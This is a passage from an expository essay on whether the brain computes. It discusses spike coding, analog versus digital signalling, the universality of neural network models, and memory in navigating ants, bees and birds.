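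Comparing neurons with gates assumes that an impulse is a 1 and its absence a 0. Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar reject this in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013). They hold that the brain computes in a broad sense, but that a train of impulses is neither the string of digits that digital computation needs nor the continuous signal that analog computation needs. The train consists of separate events, yet it is graded like a continuous signal. They conclude that neural computation is a third kind, which needs its own mathematics. Piccinini explained in a reply to a reader of the Brains Blog post *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021) that the rules of neural computation depend on properties such as the frequency and timing of the signals.

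Writing a train of impulses as a binary string can record differences that do not affect the receiving neuron. One can divide a tenth of a second of a neuron's activity into 100 one-millisecond slots and write 1 for each slot with an impulse and 0 for the rest. Moving a 1 one place to the left changes the binary number, but if the receiving neuron responds only to the rate of impulses, moving an impulse by a millisecond does not change its response. There are about 75 million ways to place five impulses in 100 slots, and that neuron would respond to all of them in the same way. Nothing in either cell determines where a slot begins or how wide it should be.

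This argument is convincing against reading impulses as the digits of a numeral, but weaker against other digital schemes. The number of impulses in a tenth of a second is always a whole number, for instance, and a receiving neuron might respond one way to fewer than five and another way to five or more. There would then be two state types, neither of which is a single impulse. Piccinini and Bahar's conclusion therefore depends on how receiving neurons respond, which may differ between pairs of cells.

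### Mixtures, timing and magnitudes

Von Neumann suggested that the nervous system is partly digital and partly analog. *The computational power of the human brain* (Gebicke-Haerter, 2023) quotes his remark that "the nervous pulses can clearly be viewed as two-valued markers". But in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), von Neumann also pointed out that nerves convey the strength of a stimulus by the frequency of their impulses. He thought that processes in the body might alternate between digital and analog, as when an impulse releases a chemical whose effect depends on its concentration.

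Gebicke-Haerter defends a more detailed version of this mixture. Transmitter leaves the axon in packets, which looks digital, while much of what happens in the dendrites is analog. Piccinini and Bahar could accept all of this, since the steps of a process can be discrete without serving as digits.

Another reply is that nervous systems may respond too quickly to rely on the rate of impulses alone. If only the rate matters, impulses are just a convenient way to send an analog quantity over a long distance, and irregularities in their timing are noise. The online textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* makes this point in its chapter on neural codes, then gives a reason to doubt that only the rate matters. A fly has to react after a neuron has received only one or two impulses, and people recognise a scene within a few hundred milliseconds, although recognition probably takes several stages. That leaves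 no time to average over many impulses at each stage, so the timing of each impulse may matter a great deal.

A code that relies on precise timing can be digital or analog. For example, a neuron might fire whenever two impulses reach it within five milliseconds of each other. Gaps of one and four milliseconds then have the same effect, so there are only two types of input, and the neuron works as an AND gate. If a shorter gap instead makes the neuron steadily more likely to fire, timing is a graded quantity, like the position of the slide on a slide rule.

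The philosopher Corey Maley argues that the brain is probably an analog computer. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he says that a physical device computes when a mechanism in it manipulates representations and responds only to the properties that do the representing. A digital machine might represent the number 86 with seven voltages, one for each binary digit, while an analog machine could use a single circuit element at 86 volts. Changing those voltages in the right way is computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not, because the circuit's temperature doesn't represent the number.

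Maley's example from nature is the noctuid moth, which must escape bats that hunt by sound. As a bat's calls get louder, the moth's ear sends impulses at a higher frequency. When the calls are faint, the moth turns away from them, and when they are loud, it flies erratically or folds its wings and drops. Maley counts the signal as analog because one magnitude, the frequency of impulses, represents another, the loudness of the sound.

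Maley and Piccinini disagree partly about what "analog" means. Piccinini and Bahar exclude impulses from analog computation because they hold that analog signals must be continuous. Maley says that analog representations can increase in steps, provided that more of one thing stands for more of another. By that definition, a train of discrete impulses can be analog. The definition also makes the claim about the brain depend on representation. A lift moves between floors by definite rules, but for Maley it does not compute, because its states represent nothing. Maley acknowledges that researchers may disagree about what counts as a representation.

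### Testing whether a signal is digital

An experimenter can test whether a signal works digitally without first deciding what it represents. They would change the signal slightly within its supposed state type and check that the receiving cell responds as before, then change it by the same amount across the supposed boundary and look for a jump in the response.

Suppose someone proposes that the moth's brain sorts its ear's signal into "far" and "near", with a boundary at 200 impulses a second. (The figures are invented.) The experimenter would stimulate the nerve directly, so that nothing else about the moth's situation changed:

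| Change in impulses per second | If the signal works digitally | If the signal is graded |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 150 | Same response | Somewhat stronger response |
| From 175 to 225 | Abrupt change | Somewhat stronger response |
| From 250 to 300 | Same response | Somewhat stronger response |

The moth might pass this test even though its ear produces a graded signal. The frequency would then be analog in Maley's sense, while the brain would use it to choose between two types of behaviour. The experimenter would repeat the test at each stage between ear and wing to find out which part of the moth does the sorting.

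None of the experiments on neurons described so far is the complete test, but some of them come close:

| What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current into the cell body (Gidon and colleagues) | Height of the impulses | Almost no change above the threshold |
| Current into the cell body (Gidon and colleagues) | Number of impulses | Increased with the current |
| Current into the dendrite (Gidon and colleagues) | Height of the dendritic spikes | Fell steeply above the threshold |
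| Recent firing (Wong-Campos and colleagues) | Height of impulses that spread back into the dendrites | Varied with the pattern of firing |

The first two rows come from the same kind of stimulus. An impulse passes the within-type part of the test when judged by height, as "all-or-none" implies. But when two currents are both above the threshold, the stronger one produces more impulses, so the difference between them appears in the impulse rate and can reach the next cell. The third row shows a spike that is not all-or-none.

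The last row concerns impulses that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, where they may help to adjust the strength of synapses. Wong-Campos and colleagues found that these impulses shrink with distance, to about 37% of their height after 211 micrometres. They spread further when the neuron's firing was speeding up and less far during long, rapid bursts. An impulse that is full-sized in the cell body can therefore vary in size in a distant dendrite.

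Gebicke-Haerter's review reports that impulses often vary in height and width, and that these differences significantly affect how much transmitter a synapse at the far end of the axon releases to the receiving cell. If so, two impulses that a theorist would both label 1 can affect the next neuron differently. The impulse then fails the test at that synapse, just as the wheel in the first section failed to implement the remainder automaton. The review also reports that some neurons produce very stable impulses. Impulses could therefore pass the test at other synapses.

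The answer also depends on the size of the effect. A small difference in the amount of transmitter might disappear at the next neuron, as noise does at a logic gate, if that neuron would fire or stay silent either way. To test this, researchers would have to widen an impulse slightly without changing its timing and record whether the next neuron's impulses changed in number or timing.

### Neurons that do without impulses

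Some neurons rarely or never fire impulses. Most neurons in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, signal through gradual changes in voltage. The neuroscientist Romain Brette explains in *Rate vs. timing* that only the ganglion cells, whose axons carry signals out of the eye, regularly produce impulses, although there is some evidence of impulses in one other type of retinal cell.

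Brette attributes the difference to distance. Gidon and colleagues found that a steady voltage in a human dendrite falls to about 37% of its strength after 195 micrometres. At that rate, less than 1% would be left after a millimetre. A graded signal can reach a neighbouring cell in the retina, but it needs renewing along the way to get from the eye to the brain. Turning it into impulses renews it but loses some of the information. Brette warns against concluding that impulses merely stand in for a graded signal and that their exact timing is unimportant.

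Graded signals also pass between neurons elsewhere in the brain. At electrical synapses, channels connect two cells directly, so a voltage change in either one spreads to the other, even if it is too small to trigger an impulse. According to Gebicke-Haerter, these connections can weaken brief signals such as impulses while letting slower changes through. A slow drift in voltage may therefore affect the neighbouring cell more than an impulse does.

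## The brain as a general-purpose computer

People who say that the brain as a whole is a computer may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence. Knowing that some neurons send all-or-none impulses and others send graded voltages is not enough to decide whether the brain is a computer.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A device that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The brain computes in some sense | Signals that a mechanism transforms by a rule and that, on some accounts, stand for something | Slide rule |
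| The brain is a digital computer | A finite set of state types at each stage, where small differences within a type have no effect | Four-function calculator |
| The brain is a universal machine with stored programs | Memory that can grow as a task requires, and stored patterns that select the operations, so that changing only the pattern changes the task | Laptop |

Evidence that the moth's brain transforms signals from its ear supports the first claim but is irrelevant to the third. Experiments on whether nerve impulses function as digits are relevant to the second.

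### A person with paper

All sides accept that a trained person with a pencil can follow any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and paper. Turing built his definition of computation on this fact. In a passage that Akhlaghpour quotes, Turing argued that a single row of squares can replace a two-dimensional sheet of paper. He added that using a limited set of symbols restricts little, because a sequence of symbols can always replace a single one.

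A person with paper has the capacity for universal computation, because the paper supplies memory that can grow as needed. Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala (2023) point out in *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain* that a network of neurons needs to be little more than a finite automaton for universal computation if it has an outside "tape", such as a stack of index cards and something to write with. They also simulated a network of model neurons that learned a finite automaton that checks whether a number is divisible by 3. The network learned the automaton's 33 rules for moving between states after 15 presentations of each rule.

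Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers without paper, so what people can compute with paper isn't evidence that the brain itself contains a universal computer. The failure doesn't rule one out either, since a laptop with very little free memory would also fail.

The ability to follow rules on paper also does not show that seeing, walking or remembering works by following a procedure. Suppose a clerk carries out a face-recognition program by hand, and the program needs a billion multiplications at ten seconds each. The clerk would need more than 300 years to identify a photograph of a friend, but would recognise the friend at a glance. The clerk's visual system therefore does not use the method the clerk used on paper. The clerk also has to see the digits, remember the current step and move the pencil to follow any written rule, so the ability to follow such rules depends on these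 abilities and cannot explain them.

Even human "computers", the people whose job was to calculate, did not always work with digits. Maley notes that they also used slide rules, and that Turing modelled only how they wrote and changed symbols.

### Networks with unlimited precision

In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent neural networks, in which signals can travel in loops, can be universal. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that a small, fixed number of units is enough, because a unit's activity is a number that can have as many digits as needed. The network simulates a machine with two stacks, which can compute anything a Turing machine can.

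*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes how one unit holds a stack, much as a point's position holds a tape in Moore's method. If the symbols from the top down are *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, *w*<sub>3</sub> and so on, the unit's activity is

*w*<sub>1</sub>/4 + *w*<sub>2</sub>/4<sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>3</sub>/4<sup>3</sup> + …

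The number 3 stands for the symbol 1, and the number 1 for the symbol 0. A stack that reads 101 is stored as an activity of 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. To put a new symbol on top, the network divides the activity by 4 and adds 3/4 for a 1 or 1/4 for a 0. To remove the top symbol, it multiplies the activity by 4 and subtracts 3 or 1. The activity is at least 3/4 if the top symbol is 1 and less than 1/2 if it is 0, so the network can always identify the top symbol.

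Like the universal fluid flows, the network lacks structural stability and requires several times the precision for every extra symbol. A real neuron that fires at most 100 times a second can produce 101 different spike counts in a second, enough for about three symbols.

The proof also assumes unlimited time. The network may take any number of steps before producing an output, whereas an animal has to respond to one sight before the next arrives. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that without these two assumptions, when precision is finite and the network takes a fixed number of steps per input, a recurrent network of threshold units can recognise only the languages that a finite automaton can.

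Siegelmann and Sontag also studied networks whose connection strengths can be any real number, including those with infinitely many digits. According to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), they proposed that no reasonable analog device could be more powerful than these networks. In theory, such a network can do things that no Turing machine can, because the digits of a single connection strength could list whether each possible program halts. But something would have to set the strength to exactly that value, and the network would only look up the answers.

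Brains have recurrent connections but lack the precision that the proof requires, so the proof establishes the capacity of an idealised network, not of a brain.

### Assemblies of neurons

A different design stores information in groups of neurons, so a larger memory needs more neurons rather than more precise ones. In *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons*, Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues (2020) use groups called assemblies, whose neurons tend to fire together and may collectively represent a face, a word or an idea. Other researchers have observed assemblies in animal brains.

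The model divides the brain into areas, each typically containing about ten million neurons in the simulations. Any two neurons in an area have a one in a thousand chance of being connected. At each step, only the 10,000 neurons with the strongest input in each area fire, which is a simple way to represent inhibition. Whenever a neuron fires just after another that connects to it, the connection becomes 10% stronger.

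These rules are enough to copy an assembly from one area to another. When the assembly fires, it excites many neurons in the second area, and the 10,000 with the strongest input then fire. At the next step these neurons also excite one another, and about half of them remain among the 10,000 that fire. After about ten steps this set hardly changes, and it forms a new assembly that fires whenever the original does. Other operations make two assemblies overlap or link them through a third. The overlap fits an experiment in which a neuron that responded to a picture of a place also began to respond to a person after the patient saw both in one picture.

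To carry out arbitrary computations, the model needs further operations that detect which assembly has just fired, make a chosen assembly fire, and switch whole areas on or off. A program combines operations in instructions such as "if nothing has just fired in area A, copy assembly *x* there". No neurons in the 2020 model run this program. Papadimitriou and colleagues acknowledge that they added the extra operations to make the system programmable, and that these operations lack the biological support of the others. The memory is also small, on the order of 1,000 bits with the numbers above and about 30 under weaker assumptions.

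Dabagia and colleagues replaced the outside program with special neurons that switch areas on and off in response to activity elsewhere. Ten areas together form a Turing machine. Six of them hold the tape as a chain of assemblies, in which each assembly sets off the next and is linked to the symbol written at its place on the tape. The machine moves along the tape by firing the next assembly in the chain, and writes by creating a new one.

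Their proof requires each area to have at least 2*T*<sup>2</sup> neurons for a computation of *T* steps. Ten million neurons per area would allow about 2,200 steps. A million steps would require two trillion neurons in each area. The whole human brain has about 86 billion, according to Gebicke-Haerter. The true requirement may be lower, since the simulated networks memorised longer sequences than the theorems guarantee. However, the simulations covered sequences and finite automata, not the complete Turing machine.

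A brain roughly meets some of the model's assumptions. Its connections strengthen with use and are partly random, and some neurons inhibit distant areas. But neurons do not fire in shared steps, and Papadimitriou and colleagues say that few other models assume, as theirs does, that connections can change in less than a second. Nobody has found ten areas wired together in the required way. The model is universal in the sense that a laptop is, because more neurons would give it more memory, but the evidence does not show that any brain has this design. *Emergent Assembly-Based Computation in a Model of the Brain* (2025), a dissertation, lists simpler things that the same model can do, such as learning to sort stimuli into classes, and a brain could do all of them without being universal.

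### The case for a memory that can be written and read

In *Memory and the Computational Brain*, the psychologist Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King argue from behaviour that animals need a memory much like a computer's. As *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition* (2021) summarises their argument, such a memory keeps storage separate from processing and returns information unchanged. It must also be addressable, so that the animal can find one record among many.

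Their main example is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then walks straight home, even without landmarks. Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east, 40 north and 10 west. It is now 20 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest, so home is about 45 metres away, to the south-south-west. To know this, the ant must add each stretch of its walk to a running total. Gallistel (2017) points out in *Learning and Representation* that the total must not fade with time, because if it shrank while the ant sat still, the ant would underestimate its distance from home.

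Food-hiding birds have to remember more. Western scrub jays make more than 30,000 caches and recover food from them weeks or months later. They remember what they hid, where and when they hid it, and which other jay was watching. If they learn after hiding some food that it goes bad quickly, they avoid those caches. Their memory of a cache must therefore stay available for a use that did not exist when they hid the food.

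A jay that can set a course from any of its 30,000 caches to any other would have about 900 million possible courses (30,000 times 29,999, though Gallistel gives about ten billion). The jay cannot have a separate inherited circuit for each course. It would be much simpler to store the 30,000 locations and use one circuit to subtract any location from any other.

Most neuroscientists think that learning changes the strengths of connections between neurons. Gallistel wrote in 2017 that nobody had proposed how such changes could encode a duration or a location in a form that later computations could use. He concluded that the brain must contain a read–write memory whose physical basis is still unknown. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes the alternative that he and others favour, which is that memories are stored in molecules inside the cell. The RNA theory is one version of this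 idea.

If Gallistel and King are right, the brain has a read-write memory, which a universal computer needs, but it may still not be universal. A car's odometer keeps a running total that does not fade, and a pocket calculator with a memory key can store and retrieve a number, but neither is a universal computer. An animal can find its way home by keeping track of two numbers of limited size, and remembering even 30,000 food caches takes only a finite list, so neither ability shows that the brain is universal.

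### Whether changing connections are enough

Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, accepts that the ant needs a memory of this kind but denies that the memory requires an unknown mechanism. Gallistel and King had criticised a model with more than two billion connections in just one of its parts, although an ant has only hundreds of thousands of neurons. Mole answers with a model of 5,151 neurons and 5,187 connections, which Ulysses Bernardet and two colleagues published in 2008.

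The model rounds the ant's heading to the nearest ten degrees, which gives 36 directions. Each direction has a column of 100 memory neurons. As the ant walks, an input neuron sends impulses to the column for its current heading, at a higher rate when the ant walks faster. Each impulse has a 5% chance of switching on any neuron in the column, and a neuron stays on once it is switched on. The number of active neurons therefore grows with the distance the ant has walked in that direction. Further layers combine the 36 totals into a direction home. When Bernardet and colleagues tested the model on the paths of real ants, its errors were about 20 degrees, similar to the ants' errors.

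The total does not fade, but it grows more slowly as more neurons become active. Ten impulses switch on about 40 of the 100 neurons, and twenty switch on about 64 rather than 80, because some impulses reach neurons that are already active. Mole says that larger columns would handle longer walks. Mole limits the reply to this one behaviour, and thinks that something like Gallistel's main claim must be right for more sophisticated cognition.

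Later experiments are evidence against the kind of memory the model uses. In *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues (2022) let ants walk away from their nests and then chilled them until they fell into a coma. When the ants recovered, they still headed in the right direction, but their memory of the distance had deteriorated. Pisokas and colleagues conclude that activity circulating among neurons cannot hold the memory.

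The results also fit a proportional loss, in which chilling reduces each stored number by the same fraction. If an ant stores its position as 20 east and 40 north, halving both numbers leaves 10 and 20, which give the same direction home and half the distance. Subtracting 15 from each would leave 5 and 25, and the ant would set off about 15 degrees off course. *Can the Insect Path Integration Memory be a Bump Attractor?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-sustaining activity by comparing its predictions with ants' behaviour.

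Pisokas and colleagues suggest that the memory is a molecular process that depends on the neurons' activity. This does not yet favour Gallistel's view, because changes in connection strength are also molecular processes.

Bees seem able to store several such memories. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, trained bumblebees with clipped wings to walk between a hive and a feeder, using only polarised light from above to find their direction. After three days they turned the light by 90 degrees. At first the bees mostly searched where the hive would have been under the old light, but over repeated trips they switched to searching the correct place. The researchers then carried bees to the feeder, so they had no outward walk to add up. The bees still headed mainly along the new correct line, but searched the old location a little too. They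 must have stored the new direction without erasing the old one.

*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* models how connections could store such a memory. A row of cells in the insect brain can represent a position by how active each cell is. With four cells for north, east, south and west, a position 40 metres north and 30 metres east would be represented by activity levels of 40, 30, −40 and −30 relative to rest. Adding two such patterns cell by cell adds the two journeys. When the insect finds food, a memory neuron sets the strength of its connection to each part of the circuit according to the current activity there. Activating the neuron later restores the pattern.

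This memory can be written and read, and it is addressed by selecting a memory neuron. Gallistel said this kind of proposal was missing. Patel and colleagues report that bumblebees have 15 to 20 neurons of a suitable shape on each side of the brain. If each held one journey, the bee could store at most about 40, so its memory would not grow as a computer's can. Nobody has shown that these neurons store journeys. In fruit flies, however, *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* identifies a process that changes connection strengths in the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

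Evidence from birds bears on the question of addresses. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* reviews recordings from chickadees as they hid seeds in a grid of identical compartments. Each time a bird hid a seed, a small share of its hippocampal neurons produced a distinctive pattern of activity, or "barcode", and a very similar barcode returned when the bird retrieved that seed. *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?* (Smulders and Cheng, 2025) notes that the barcode seems to return only after the bird has started to retrieve the seed. This suggests that the place reminds the bird of the cache, and a network of modified connections could produce that kind of recall. A barcode that appeared while the bird was elsewhere, choosing where to go, would be better evidence that the bird can search its memory at will.

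*What is memory?* reports a clear consensus that groups of connections between neurons store memories in mammals. Critics object that these connections are unstable. According to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, most of their proteins have half-lives of two to five days, so less than 2% of the original molecules would remain after a month. This objection is weak by itself, because a connection could persist while its molecules are replaced, just as a wall keeps its shape when its bricks are replaced one at a time. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes stronger evidence from experiments in which rodents regained a fear memory after researchers had chemically undone the strengthening of the relevant connections. The strengths of those connections could not have been the only store of the memory. It might still lie in which neurons connect to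 which, and the same paper acknowledges that the molecular account lacks a well-tested mechanism.

An experiment on bees could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would change the connection strengths of one candidate neuron from the pattern for "five metres east" to the pattern for "five metres north", and see whether the bee walked north. If it still walked east, but walked north after they altered a molecule inside the cell, they would have found the mechanism Gallistel's account needs.

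### Disputes over the word "computer"

When Maley says the brain is literally a computer, he means the first of the three claims. He denies that a computer must have software, a requirement he attributes to Brette, or some kind of universality, a requirement he attributes to Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap. Analog computers meet neither requirement, yet engineers have always called them computers.

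He also says he would be wrong that a part of the brain computes if that part has no representations, or if its mechanisms respond to anything besides the property that does the representing. The second condition sets a demanding standard. If the frequency of a neuron's impulses represents loudness but their width also affects the next cell, then the condition, read strictly, rules out computation at that connection unless the width represents something too.

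Brette's requirement fits the way most people use the word "computer". A laptop's owner can copy a program to another laptop and leave the first machine unchanged. Learning to ride a bicycle changes the brain, and no one can separate the skill from that brain and install it elsewhere. Calling the brain a computer may therefore suggest a division between program and machine that does not exist.

People's ability to follow a new rule without practice is evidence for something like a program in the brain. Someone who hears "press the left button for words with an even number of letters" can do this immediately and switch to the opposite rule a moment later, so some temporary state in the brain must select the operations. Brette's objection would be much weaker if researchers found that state, rewrote it and saw the person follow a different rule. It would be stronger if they found that every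 new rule required its own lasting changes throughout the circuits that carry it out. Neither result would show that the brain is universal, because a machine can accept a few short instructions without being able to run every program.

Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, argue that both sides focus too much on which functions a system can compute. They list seven ways in which real computing differs from a Turing machine's, including interaction with the surroundings, many processes at once and operation in real time. These differences do not change which functions a machine can compute, but they matter a lot to an animal. Petters and Jung compare basic computations to bricks, because houses can differ even if clay and concrete bricks are interchangeable.

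Walking depends on when the nervous system produces its outputs as well as what they are. A program could compute the same function as a walker's nervous system by calculating the right movement of each leg from a complete record of the ground and the body's motion. But if it took a minute per step, a body it controlled would fall over. Moving also changes what a person sees and feels, so later inputs do not exist until earlier outputs have taken effect.

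Petters and Jung are right that proofs of universality leave this out. But ordinary computers already control walking robots, so the omission does not show that no digital machine can do it, and Petters and Jung do not claim that it does. Gebicke-Haerter goes further and concludes that the brain's methods cannot be reduced to a Turing machine's. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that the brain computes functions a Turing machine cannot.

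How much the process matters probably varies with the task. A person can pause during long division and still get the same result, so a description of the steps and their order captures most of what matters. But pausing halfway through catching a ball means missing it. Researchers could test other abilities by delaying or interrupting the inputs. If recognising a face or recalling a name tolerated such changes as well as long division does, Petters and Jung's argument would matter less for those abilities.
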